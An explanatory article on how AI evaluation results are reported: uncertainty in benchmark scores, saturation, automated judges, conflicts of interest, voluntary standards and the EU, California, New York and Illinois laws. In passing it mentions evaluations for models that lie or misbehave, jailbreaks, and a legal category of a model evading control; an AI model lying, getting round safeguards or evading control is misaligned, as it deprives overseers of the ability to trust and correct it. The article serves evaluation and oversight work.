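# Reporting standards for AI evaluations: uncertainty, saturation, automated judges and conflicts of interest

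## What an AI evaluation report contains and who relies on it

An AI evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations measure ability in a field such as hacking or biology, and others look for unwanted behaviour such as lying. A few assess a company's safety procedures, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Most people see only a document about the tests: a developer's model card or system card, a benchmark paper, a leaderboard, or a report by an outside body. A reporting standard, which may be voluntary or binding, sets out what such a document must or should contain.

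### The model card

A model card is a developer's structured document on a model's uses, test results and limits. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed releasing a one- to two-page card with each trained model. (Later works usually cite the paper as 2019, because it was presented at a conference that January.) The authors, most of whom worked at Google, were responding to faults discovered only after companies had put models into use, such as the disproportionate errors of commercial vision systems on darker-skinned women.

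"Model Cards for Model Reporting" outlines a model card with nine headings: Model Details, Intended Use, Factors, Metrics, Evaluation Data, Training Data, Quantitative Analyses, Ethical Considerations, and Caveats and Recommendations. Under Metrics, in response to the prompt "Approaches to uncertainty and variability", developers should explain how they calculated the measurements. The examples given are standard deviation, variance, confidence intervals and KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ). Developers should also explain how they arrived at those values, for instance by averaging five runs. The one-column summary of the outline shortens the prompt to "Variation approaches", which is easy to miss. Under Quantitative Analyses, developers should also provide confidence interval values "when possible".

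A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Mitchell and colleagues thought intervals especially important because a model card breaks results down by group and condition, which leaves fewer test cases behind each figure. Their sample card for a smile detector includes 95% intervals computed by bootstrap resampling, which recalculates the score on many random redraws of the test data.

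"Model Cards for Model Reporting", the paper that introduced the model card, asks developers to report uncertainty but lets them tailor the whole outline to their case. It asks for less on conflicts of interest. The card should name the developer, and readers are expected to infer possible conflicts from the name. The paper acknowledges that a card is only as accurate as its writer is honest. It describes standardisation tight enough to prevent misleading cards as unlikely in the near term, and suggests third-party audits as a complement.

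The outline also predates the models that now matter most. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the outline suits a single-purpose classifier better than a general-purpose model with dozens of published scores. It has no dedicated place for safety tests and no rule for tying each claimed ability to a prompt, a metric and a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models). Among other templates, FactSheets cover an AI service, Datasheets a dataset and BenchmarkCards a benchmark, and none of them gives a reader one model's results across all its tests.

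### Longer reports, and the decisions that rest on them

Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, now publish a longer document with each major release, called a system card, which covers the model, its safeguards and its safety evaluations. Developers use these evaluations to decide whether to release the model and on what terms. According to NPR, they test, fix and test again before they decide. If a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, they may make it refuse certain tasks for the general public, and if it misbehaves, they may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Customers, researchers and officials get the system card after the developer has decided, so they can use it to judge that decision and to make their own, but rarely to change the developer's.

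Benchmark papers and leaderboards serve people who compare models. A benchmark's makers write its paper mostly for other researchers, explaining what the items are and how to score them. A leaderboard's operator lists many models' scores side by side, and a company choosing a model to build on may rely on that list alone. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so a buyer who wants a second party's measurement will usually not find one.

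Outside bodies write the remaining documents. A third-party audit report, in the broad sense, is an outside body's report on a developer's model, claims or safety practices. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, sees such work as a way to confirm a developer's safety claims, add an independent method and bring in expertise the developer lacks. Many of these are evaluation reports, in which a government institute, a university group or a non-profit tests a model and publishes its findings. Some evaluators now work on the developer's premises. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

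An audit in the narrower sense goes further than testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An evaluator might measure how often a model completes a hacking task, while an auditor would also use confidential records to check whether the company protected the model from theft as it had promised. The paper calls for every audit report to set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public might get a redacted version, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would read the full text.

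They expect several groups to rely on such reports. Businesses and government agencies could buy AI systems without each doing its own tests, insurers could price a developer's risks, and investors could tell careful companies from careless ones. Most of this is still a plan. On their four-level scale of assurance, the best current practice reaches the lowest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. In September 2026, executives of six AI and chip companies signed a White House document with voluntary pledges, including one to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

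In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined how far decisions rest on outside reports. They collected 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. For 154 of 179 findings of significant risk (86%), they found no specific and proportionate fix that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. A company may well fix a fault without crediting the outsider who found it, so the 86% does not measure inaction. The researchers also traced some uptake in public policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

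### From a test item to a published sentence

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's federal innovation ministry (ISED), gives an example in which a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. A report might state this result as "the model answers 83% of questions correctly". Several people make choices before such a figure is reported, and different kinds of error can enter during that process.

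Someone first chose the items, the single questions or tasks in the benchmark. Nobody cares about these hundred questions as such. They stand in for a much larger class of similar ones, and another hundred from that class would have produced a somewhat different score. The typical size of this chance error is the standard error. For a simple share of right answers it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of items:

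√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

ISED gives the 95% confidence interval as 74% to 89%. A rival model with 87 right answers would have an interval of about 79% to 92% by the same kind of calculation. The two ranges overlap over most of their length, so the four-point lead may be luck. (Overlap is a rough check. If both models answered the same questions, an item-by-item comparison is sharper.)

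The choice of items also introduces errors that no interval covers. The questions may not measure the ability that the evaluator names, which is a failure of construct validity. The model's training data may have included the items or their answers, which evaluators call contamination. Every benchmark also has a ceiling, because it can't measure ability beyond its hardest question. On an easy set of 100 questions, leading models might score 96 and 98, with intervals of roughly 90–98% and 93–99%. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. Faulty items lower the ceiling. If the answer key is wrong for five of the 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95.

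A run is one attempt by a model at an item or a whole benchmark. The same model may answer the same question differently on the next run, which is another source of chance error. The evaluator reaches the model through a harness, meaning the software, prompts and tools of the test, and different prompts can shift the score considerably. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, takes time. This matters a great deal in tests of dangerous abilities, because a hurried evaluator may record a low score that looks reassuring. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with the model Astra before release. SecureBio got four, and it cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says that independent evaluations often need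 20 business days or more.

The next step is grading. A multiple-choice answer either matches the key or does not, but someone or something has to read a free-text answer, often an automated judge, which is a language model that grades another model's outputs. Suppose the model got 80 answers right and 20 wrong. If the judge rejects one of the right answers and accepts four of the wrong ones, the score is 80 − 1 + 4 = 83. A larger test would not correct this error. With 10,000 items and the same error rates, the interval would shrink to less than one point on either side of 83 and exclude the true value of 80. ISED therefore asks evaluators to have people spot-check the grades, and to disclose how many they checked and how.

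The evaluator now averages the grades, which removes detail. Dhar and colleagues found that a safety score of 80.6 for the open model OLMo 2 was a single average over six datasets, so a reader could not tell whether the model did badly on toxicity, bias or made-up facts. Labels can also hide what was tested. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to an accuracy figure published by the comparison site Artificial Analysis. That figure covers only the advanced-mathematics part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family.

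Finally, someone writes the sentence that reports the result, and decides whether to include the uncertainty interval and which other scores to leave out. The wording can exaggerate a result even if every statement is true. For example, Dhar and colleagues report that Qwen3's developers announced in their release post that the model family's training covered 119 languages, but did not make clear in which of them they had evaluated the models.

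A conflict of interest, meaning a tie or incentive that could bias an evaluator's work or its publication, can act at any of these points. The clearest case is a developer testing its own product. Brundage and colleagues mention pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Outside evaluators have ties too. Brundage and colleagues also observe that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. NPR quotes a disclosure by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that its work with unreleased models and its free computing access "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". No formula gives the size of this effect, as one does for chance error, but a reader who knows of a tie can at least look for a measurement by someone without it.

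### Running, reporting and interpreting

Readers often confuse three kinds of guidance. A standard for running evaluations sets out what the evaluator should do, for example have a person regrade 50 of the automated judge's verdicts. A reporting standard requires the evaluator to report how many verdicts the person regraded and how often the person and the judge disagreed. Guidance for interpretation covers what anyone may conclude from the result. It may include a decision rule, which is fixed in advance and determines what conclusion, such as "below the threshold", follows from a result and its uncertainty.

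Current documents cover different parts of this work. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments on its draft NIST AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft begins with running a test, and its first practices, as Princeton researchers list them in a public comment, are to define clear objectives and select benchmarks that meet them. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, expressly excludes building evaluations and interpreting their results. ISED's post deals mainly with reporting and sets no score at which a model counts as safe. In its part on interpretation, ISED asks for information (intervals, signs of saturation, the evaluator's ties) from which readers can draw their own conclusions.

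A developer can fully comply with a reporting standard and still describe a poor test. The report is useful even then, because readers can see that the test was poor, but compliance does not show that a test is good. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure of how completely a benchmark's documentation fills in the expected fields, which they say captures "adequacy not rigor". Readers can also draw a wrong conclusion from a sound test that is fully reported. For example, a model that fails most written questions on virology might still be useful to someone in a laboratory.

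Different readers also need different things from the same report. When Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could repeat the test, and every policy participant wanted to know who had reported the result. Some details cannot go to every reader. For example, a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain correct instructions for building one. For such tests, ISED suggests that the public version explain how the evaluator made and validated the questions, with invented examples if possible, and that the evaluator share the actual questions only with recipients who need them and whom it has vetted.

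## The voluntary reporting standards

About ten voluntary documents give guidance on reporting AI evaluations. Government institutes wrote some of them, and researchers and companies wrote the rest. Their scopes differ widely, so the right choice depends on the kind of evaluation the report covers. A guide to multiple-choice benchmarks is of little help with a report on attempts to break a model's safeguards, and a guide to either is unsuitable for an audit of a company.

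### Government guidance

Other government guides to evaluation build on or refer to NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. An international guide published in July still linked to the January draft, so a report that claims to follow AI 800-2 should name the version. The NIST centre responsible for it has since changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

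NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems as developers, deployers or third-party testers. It covers only automated benchmarks. The first part covers setting objectives and choosing a benchmark, the second running the test, and the third analysis and reporting. Readers who already have results can start with the third part. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes that part's practices as analysing the results statistically, sharing the details and data, and qualifying the claims. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as averages. It also lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model read and wrote during the test, as an "emerging" practice.

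The Princeton researchers like this structure but think the draft gives too much weight to accuracy. Suppose two AI agents each complete 70% of their tasks. One fails on the same tasks every time, so its owner can avoid assigning it those tasks. The other fails on different tasks in each run, so its owner can't predict when to step in. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two agents. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They want reports to show how much each task's outcome varies between runs. They call their findings preliminary, and the framework they recommend is their own, but the example of the two agents does not depend on that framework.

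An outside evaluator who is new to the work would do better to start with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its guide follows the order of the work, from setting objectives to debugging, and is written for evaluators who use existing tests. It does not cover the construction of tests, the interpretation of results, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, or tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It also leaves out tests of agents, although NAAIMES thinks many of the guide's practices carry over to them. For the topics it omits, the guide refers readers to AI 800-2 and a protocol by METR.

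Most of the NAAIMES guide is about running a test, but following it also produces the records that a good report needs. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the prompts, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers), whether the safeguards were on, and how they split the test items. An evaluator who adjusts the prompts until the score rises cannot fairly report that score, because the prompts now suit those particular items. NAAIMES therefore suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

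That split is expensive on a small benchmark. With 100 items, an evaluator might have 25 left for the reported score. If the model answers 83% of them correctly, the standard error is

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 25) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points,

about twice the 3.8 points for the full hundred. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more than the share. A report should in any case say how many items went into each set, since a reader who sees "a 100-item benchmark" will otherwise assume that all 100 count towards the score.

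ISED's post on what evaluators should share is shorter and broader, covering any kind of evaluation by a developer, a government or anyone else. It lists five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test and the use it relates to, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Some of the detail is easy to overlook. A test that gives the model one attempt at each question is weak evidence about an attacker who rephrases a request hundreds of times. The date of a dataset also matters, because the answers to some questions change, such as who is prime minister of Canada. ISED wants fuller disclosure where a system's potential impact and risk are greater. Because this is a blog post with no test of whether a report conforms, it works best as a final check on any report. ISED also links to a report template from CAISI for evaluators who would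 rather fill in a form.

Developers writing a model card can consult NIST AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, in which Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) drafted templates for public documents about datasets and models of every type, from language models to simple predictive ones. The model template has eight main fields, including intended use, training, evaluation and governance. It covers only the model, and not, for example, a filter that screens the model's answers, so a developer would have to adapt it for a system card. Amironesei and Dunietz left whole systems for later because they consider system documentation a less mature practice.

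AI 300-1 is a "zero draft", NIST's term for a proposal that it intends to hand to a standards body. NIST accepted input until 16 September 2026 for a further and possibly final revision. The text then goes to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI proposes the text to the international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, and that committee accepts it, experts from other countries can rewrite it. In the draft, as in such standards, "shall" marks a condition for claiming conformity and "should" marks a recommendation, and neither creates a legal duty.

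NIST has other documents with similar numbers that are not reporting standards. NIST AI 800-3 covers statistical models for benchmark scores. NIST AI 200-2, introduced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment. It was open for comment until 6 October.

### Proposals from researchers and companies

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. It was written first for chemical and biological tests, but much of it would also apply to tests of other dangerous abilities. Its criteria fall into six categories: the relevance of the test to a real threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's results, a baseline such as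 human performance, and the interpretation of the results. A developer can fill in its three-page template, and an outsider can use the criteria to check whether a finished report has enough detail to judge the test.

Audit Cards, which Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed in April 2025, cover the circumstances of an evaluation more than its technique. They argue that a sound test can still mislead readers who don't know who ran it and under what conditions. A card has six features: the auditor's identity, the scope, the method, the auditor's access to the model and other resources, the integrity of the process, and the review arrangements. SecureBio's four days with Astra, for example, would go under access. Audit Cards are therefore the natural choice for a third-party audit report, and an evaluator could attach one to a report that follows AI 800-2 or STREAM for the technical part.

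Two further proposals have almost the same name. EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues (November 2025), summarise the evaluations of a single model. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues (June 2026), put results from leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs into one format so that people can compare them, with separate views for researchers and other readers. The cards treat missing information as unreported, so if a source does not state the number of runs, that field stays blank instead of assuming one run. A buyer comparing models will get more from Evaluation Cards than from any of the writing guides.

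The industry documents cover the relationship between a developer and an outside evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum published its report on third-party assessments in August 2025, and OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May 2026. They are most relevant before an assessment starts, when the two sides have to agree on its purpose. Both come from the industry being evaluated, so an outside evaluator has good reason to read them alongside something developers did not write, such as Audit Cards.

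### Fixed templates and flexible ones

The main argument for a fixed template is that it lets readers compare reports. Dhar and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century chemists had no agreed convention on atomic weights and, in good faith, published conflicting formulas for the same compound until a congress in Karlsruhe set common standards. Evaluators can cause similar confusion when they count repeated attempts differently. One might report the average over five attempts, and another the share of questions the model got right at least once. If the template had a field for this choice, readers would notice the difference at once. They would also spot an omission more easily, because the field would be blank.

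But tests vary so much that any long list of compulsory fields will include some that make no sense for a given report. The original model card had this problem with general-purpose models. ISED also cautions that rigid formats encourage gaming. A developer could fill in every field and still tell the reader little. ISED still expects evaluators to make increasing use of templates, provided the templates remain flexible.

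Business groups have also argued for flexibility. Commenting on an earlier NIST outline, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised exceptions for security, privacy and proprietary information, and a template that did not over-specify the format. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, wanted firmer guidance. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, it told NIST that organisations need clearer advice on what to document first and how often to update it.

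Amironesei and Dunietz try to satisfy both sides with a minimal base template and stricter "profiles". Anyone may write a profile for a particular field, country or level of risk. A profile can make an optional field recommended or required, and it can add new fields, but it cannot relax the base template's requirements. A government buyer could therefore write a profile that requires outside evaluation and confidence intervals, and refuse any model card that does not conform to it.

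Without such a profile, conformity requires very little. The base template for models requires only the field that identifies the model, so a card that only named the model would conform. The draft also contains a stricter default profile, which adds a short description of the model and, where outsiders can use the model on set terms, the licence. This profile recommends the evaluation field, including the method and the results, but does not require it, so a card with no test results could still conform. Evaluation by outsiders and measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, remain optional in the default profile.

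The base had to be minimal to fit every model in every country, but AI 300-1 requires a claim of conformity to specify whether it refers to the base or to a named profile. This detail matters because buyers could learn a lot about testing from a claim of conformity to a strict, named profile, but almost nothing from "Conforms to AI 300-1" alone.

If a card has no entry for third-party evaluation, the reader can't tell whether nobody outside the company tested the model or somebody did and the company left it out. Amironesei and Dunietz address a similar problem in the draft's default profile for datasets, where the field on annotation (the labels that people add to data) lets a developer state that no annotation took place. They don't provide the same option for third-party evaluation of models. An explicit "none" takes a few seconds to write and would fit almost any report, so it seems a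 good candidate for a compulsory entry even in a flexible template.

### What evaluators may withhold

All of these standards have to allow for some secrecy. ISED's default is to disclose as much as possible, but it discusses three kinds of material that evaluators may withhold: dangerous test items, methods of attack, and test sets that would lose their value if published. The public gets the least detail, while governments and other trusted bodies may see more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings, including the weaknesses, to fix their models.

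DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI, shows how much can be public when the questions are secret. Scale withholds the data, but FedScoop reported that the test has 600 questions, chosen by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge. A Scale researcher also described the kind of question it includes, such as how to synthesise a protein, which might serve a good purpose or a bad one. Scale tested roughly 30 models and reported an average accuracy of about 50% and a top score of about 67%. Outsiders can learn from these details what the test covers and how its makers checked it, but they cannot look for errors in the answer key themselves. They have to trust Scale and CAISSI or persuade one of them to give a third party access.

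A full account of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) would teach readers how to carry it out. ISED suggests sending the details securely to the developer or to a government institute, and giving the public a general description from which nobody could work out the prompts.

In the third case, the questions are harmless ones, about history or algebra for example, but publishing them risks contamination. Some benchmark makers add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps people detect whether a model has trained on the file. ISED considers it generally difficult to keep public material out of training data and proposes that evaluators never release a benchmark in full. The unreleased part serves as a control. If a model scored 90% on the public questions and 70% on hidden ones of equal difficulty, the gap would suggest that it had trained on the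 public ones.

Evaluators disagree on how many test questions to hide. Hiding a small set may not be enough, because a developer can generate thousands of questions similar to the released ones and train on those. ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion reduces the risk substantially. It recommends that impartial third parties, including members of its own network, keep the hidden sets. NIST has begun to do this on a larger scale. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reported that specialists can submit datasets in their own fields, developers can submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

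Secrecy of this kind conflicts with the advice to publish transcripts. Researchers at Princeton University want AI 800-2 to treat transcripts as a precondition for any meaningful evaluation of an agent's safety. In a customer-service test, they used transcripts to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores did not show. But a transcript contains the test item, and in a weapons test it may also contain a correct answer. The two positions are compatible if evaluators publish transcripts of harmless tests and share those of dangerous or hidden tests with vetted readers. A report then has to say which transcripts exist and who has seen them.

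Commercial secrecy is harder to justify to a reader. ISED's three cases protect either the public or the test itself, but Amironesei and Dunietz also tell developers to leave proprietary information out of public documents. If a developer cannot disclose a test dataset, they recommend that it still describe what readers need to know, but only as far as is consistent with its own objectives. That wording would let a developer hide an embarrassing choice of test questions as easily as a dangerous one. A report that withholds something should therefore give a specific reason. A vetted outsider could check the claim "We withheld the items because they describe how to make a toxin", but usually couldn't check "for proprietary reasons".

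### Scope and status

| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks of language models and agents | Initial public draft, January 2026; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| Amironesei and Dunietz, NIST AI 300-1 | Public documents on models and datasets | Initial public draft, July 2026; input closed 16 September 2026 |
| NAAIMES best-practice guide | Automated evaluation of language models with existing tests | Published July 2026 |
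| ISED post | Reports on any AI evaluation | Blog post |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks in developers' reports | Research proposal, August 2025 |
| Audit Cards | Circumstances of an audit or evaluation | Research proposal, April 2025 |
| EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) | Evaluations of a single model | Research proposal, November 2025 |
| Evaluation Cards | Published results across models and benchmarks | Research proposal, June 2026 |
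| Frontier Model Forum report | Third-party assessments | Industry report, August 2025 |
| OpenAI playbook | Third-party evaluations | Company document, May 2026 |

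## Laws and codes that require evaluation or audit reports

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to produce some kind of report. The laws differ in which of four duties they impose: to evaluate a model, to report the results to an authority, to publish them, and to undergo an outside audit. A company may have to test its model but show the results only to a regulator, or it may have to publish a summary of its tests although no law specifies which tests to run. Omitting a result from a system card may therefore be legal.

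### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods. This must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

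Annex XI of the Act sets out what the provider must write down: its evaluation strategies and results, its criteria and metrics, and how it looked for the limitations of the model. The provider has to keep this file up to date and hand it over when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. The Act does not require the provider to publish any test result. (It does require a public summary of the training data, which is a separate document.)

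Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the Code has more legal weight than the voluntary standards because Article 55 lets a provider rely on it to demonstrate compliance. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other means. Most large Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

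Under that chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, with an interim report in the meantime. In the report, the signatory must justify its decision to release the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe the evaluations' tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with human performance. It attaches any available reports by outside evaluators, whom the Code requires it to involve, with some exceptions. For its most capable models, the signatory generally has to update the report at least every six months.

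The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the company from picking flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss dangerous behaviour. If a model behaved dangerously in 10% of its runs, there would be about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five samples showed it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which it would need to detect such behaviour reliably.

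Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is true within the test and not caused by a fault in the method. If a model fails at hacking because a tool in the harness is broken, the low score lacks internal validity. External validity is how well the result predicts behaviour outside the test, for example against a company's real network. Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. The Code sets no minimum sample size and no maximum width for a confidence interval, so the signatory has to argue that its own numbers are good enough.

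The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories promise to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but it can omit the random samples that the AI Office receives. An outsider who finds no sample sizes in a system card can't tell whether the AI Office has them.

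These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also restrict a model, order its withdrawal from the market, or require the provider to reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the Act, not of the Code, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

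### California's transparency report

California was the first US state to act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", defined as those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

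Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These items do not include test results. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their own safety framework. A system card that contains all the required information counts as the report.

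The entry on outside evaluators, which is optional in AI 300-1, is compulsory here. A large developer doesn't have to use an outside evaluator, but if it didn't, it has to disclose that.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The duty to summarise results therefore does not cover tests for biased hiring advice or scores on mathematics benchmarks. The law does not mention confidence intervals, sample sizes or automated judges.

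The law requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities. It does not list any tests that a developer must run. If a developer promises in its framework to run every hacking task 200 times, the state can penalise it for doing only 50 runs. A promise of "rigorous testing" would be much harder to enforce, so cautious company lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

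The same mechanism can make a voluntary standard binding. Frameworks must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a developer commits in its framework to reporting under STREAM, for instance, which is a research proposal, it becomes obliged to do so.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries go only to the state and are exempt from its public records law. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from the documents they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

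SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This provision probably matters most to people who write safety claims. A company that wrote "our tests rule out meaningful help with biological weapons" based on 20 easy questions might have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

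The California Legislature set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% or more in the EU.

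### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied much of this design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). The transparency requirements are in § 1421 and the reporting duties in § 1422 (New York State Senate, *RAISE Act*). Developers must post a transparency report at or before release, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the role of third parties (PolicyRisk, *New York S 8828*). Lawmakers dropped an audit requirement from earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026)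 but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

From 1 January 2027, New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the developer's owners and addresses but includes nothing about how the model performed. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner after a material change. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50 (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, so the duties may become more detailed.

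According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an annual audit start a year later. The duty to produce a transparency report has no later start date, so during 2027 Illinois will require large developers to summarise assessments made under frameworks that only other states oblige them to have.

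The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a transparency report with the same contents as California's, except that large developers must also provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A system card counts as the report in both states, so a company could use one document for both if it added the machine-readable summaries.

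From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor's report has to include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and reports, and any material deviations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them
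- the method of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Act also bars financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes.

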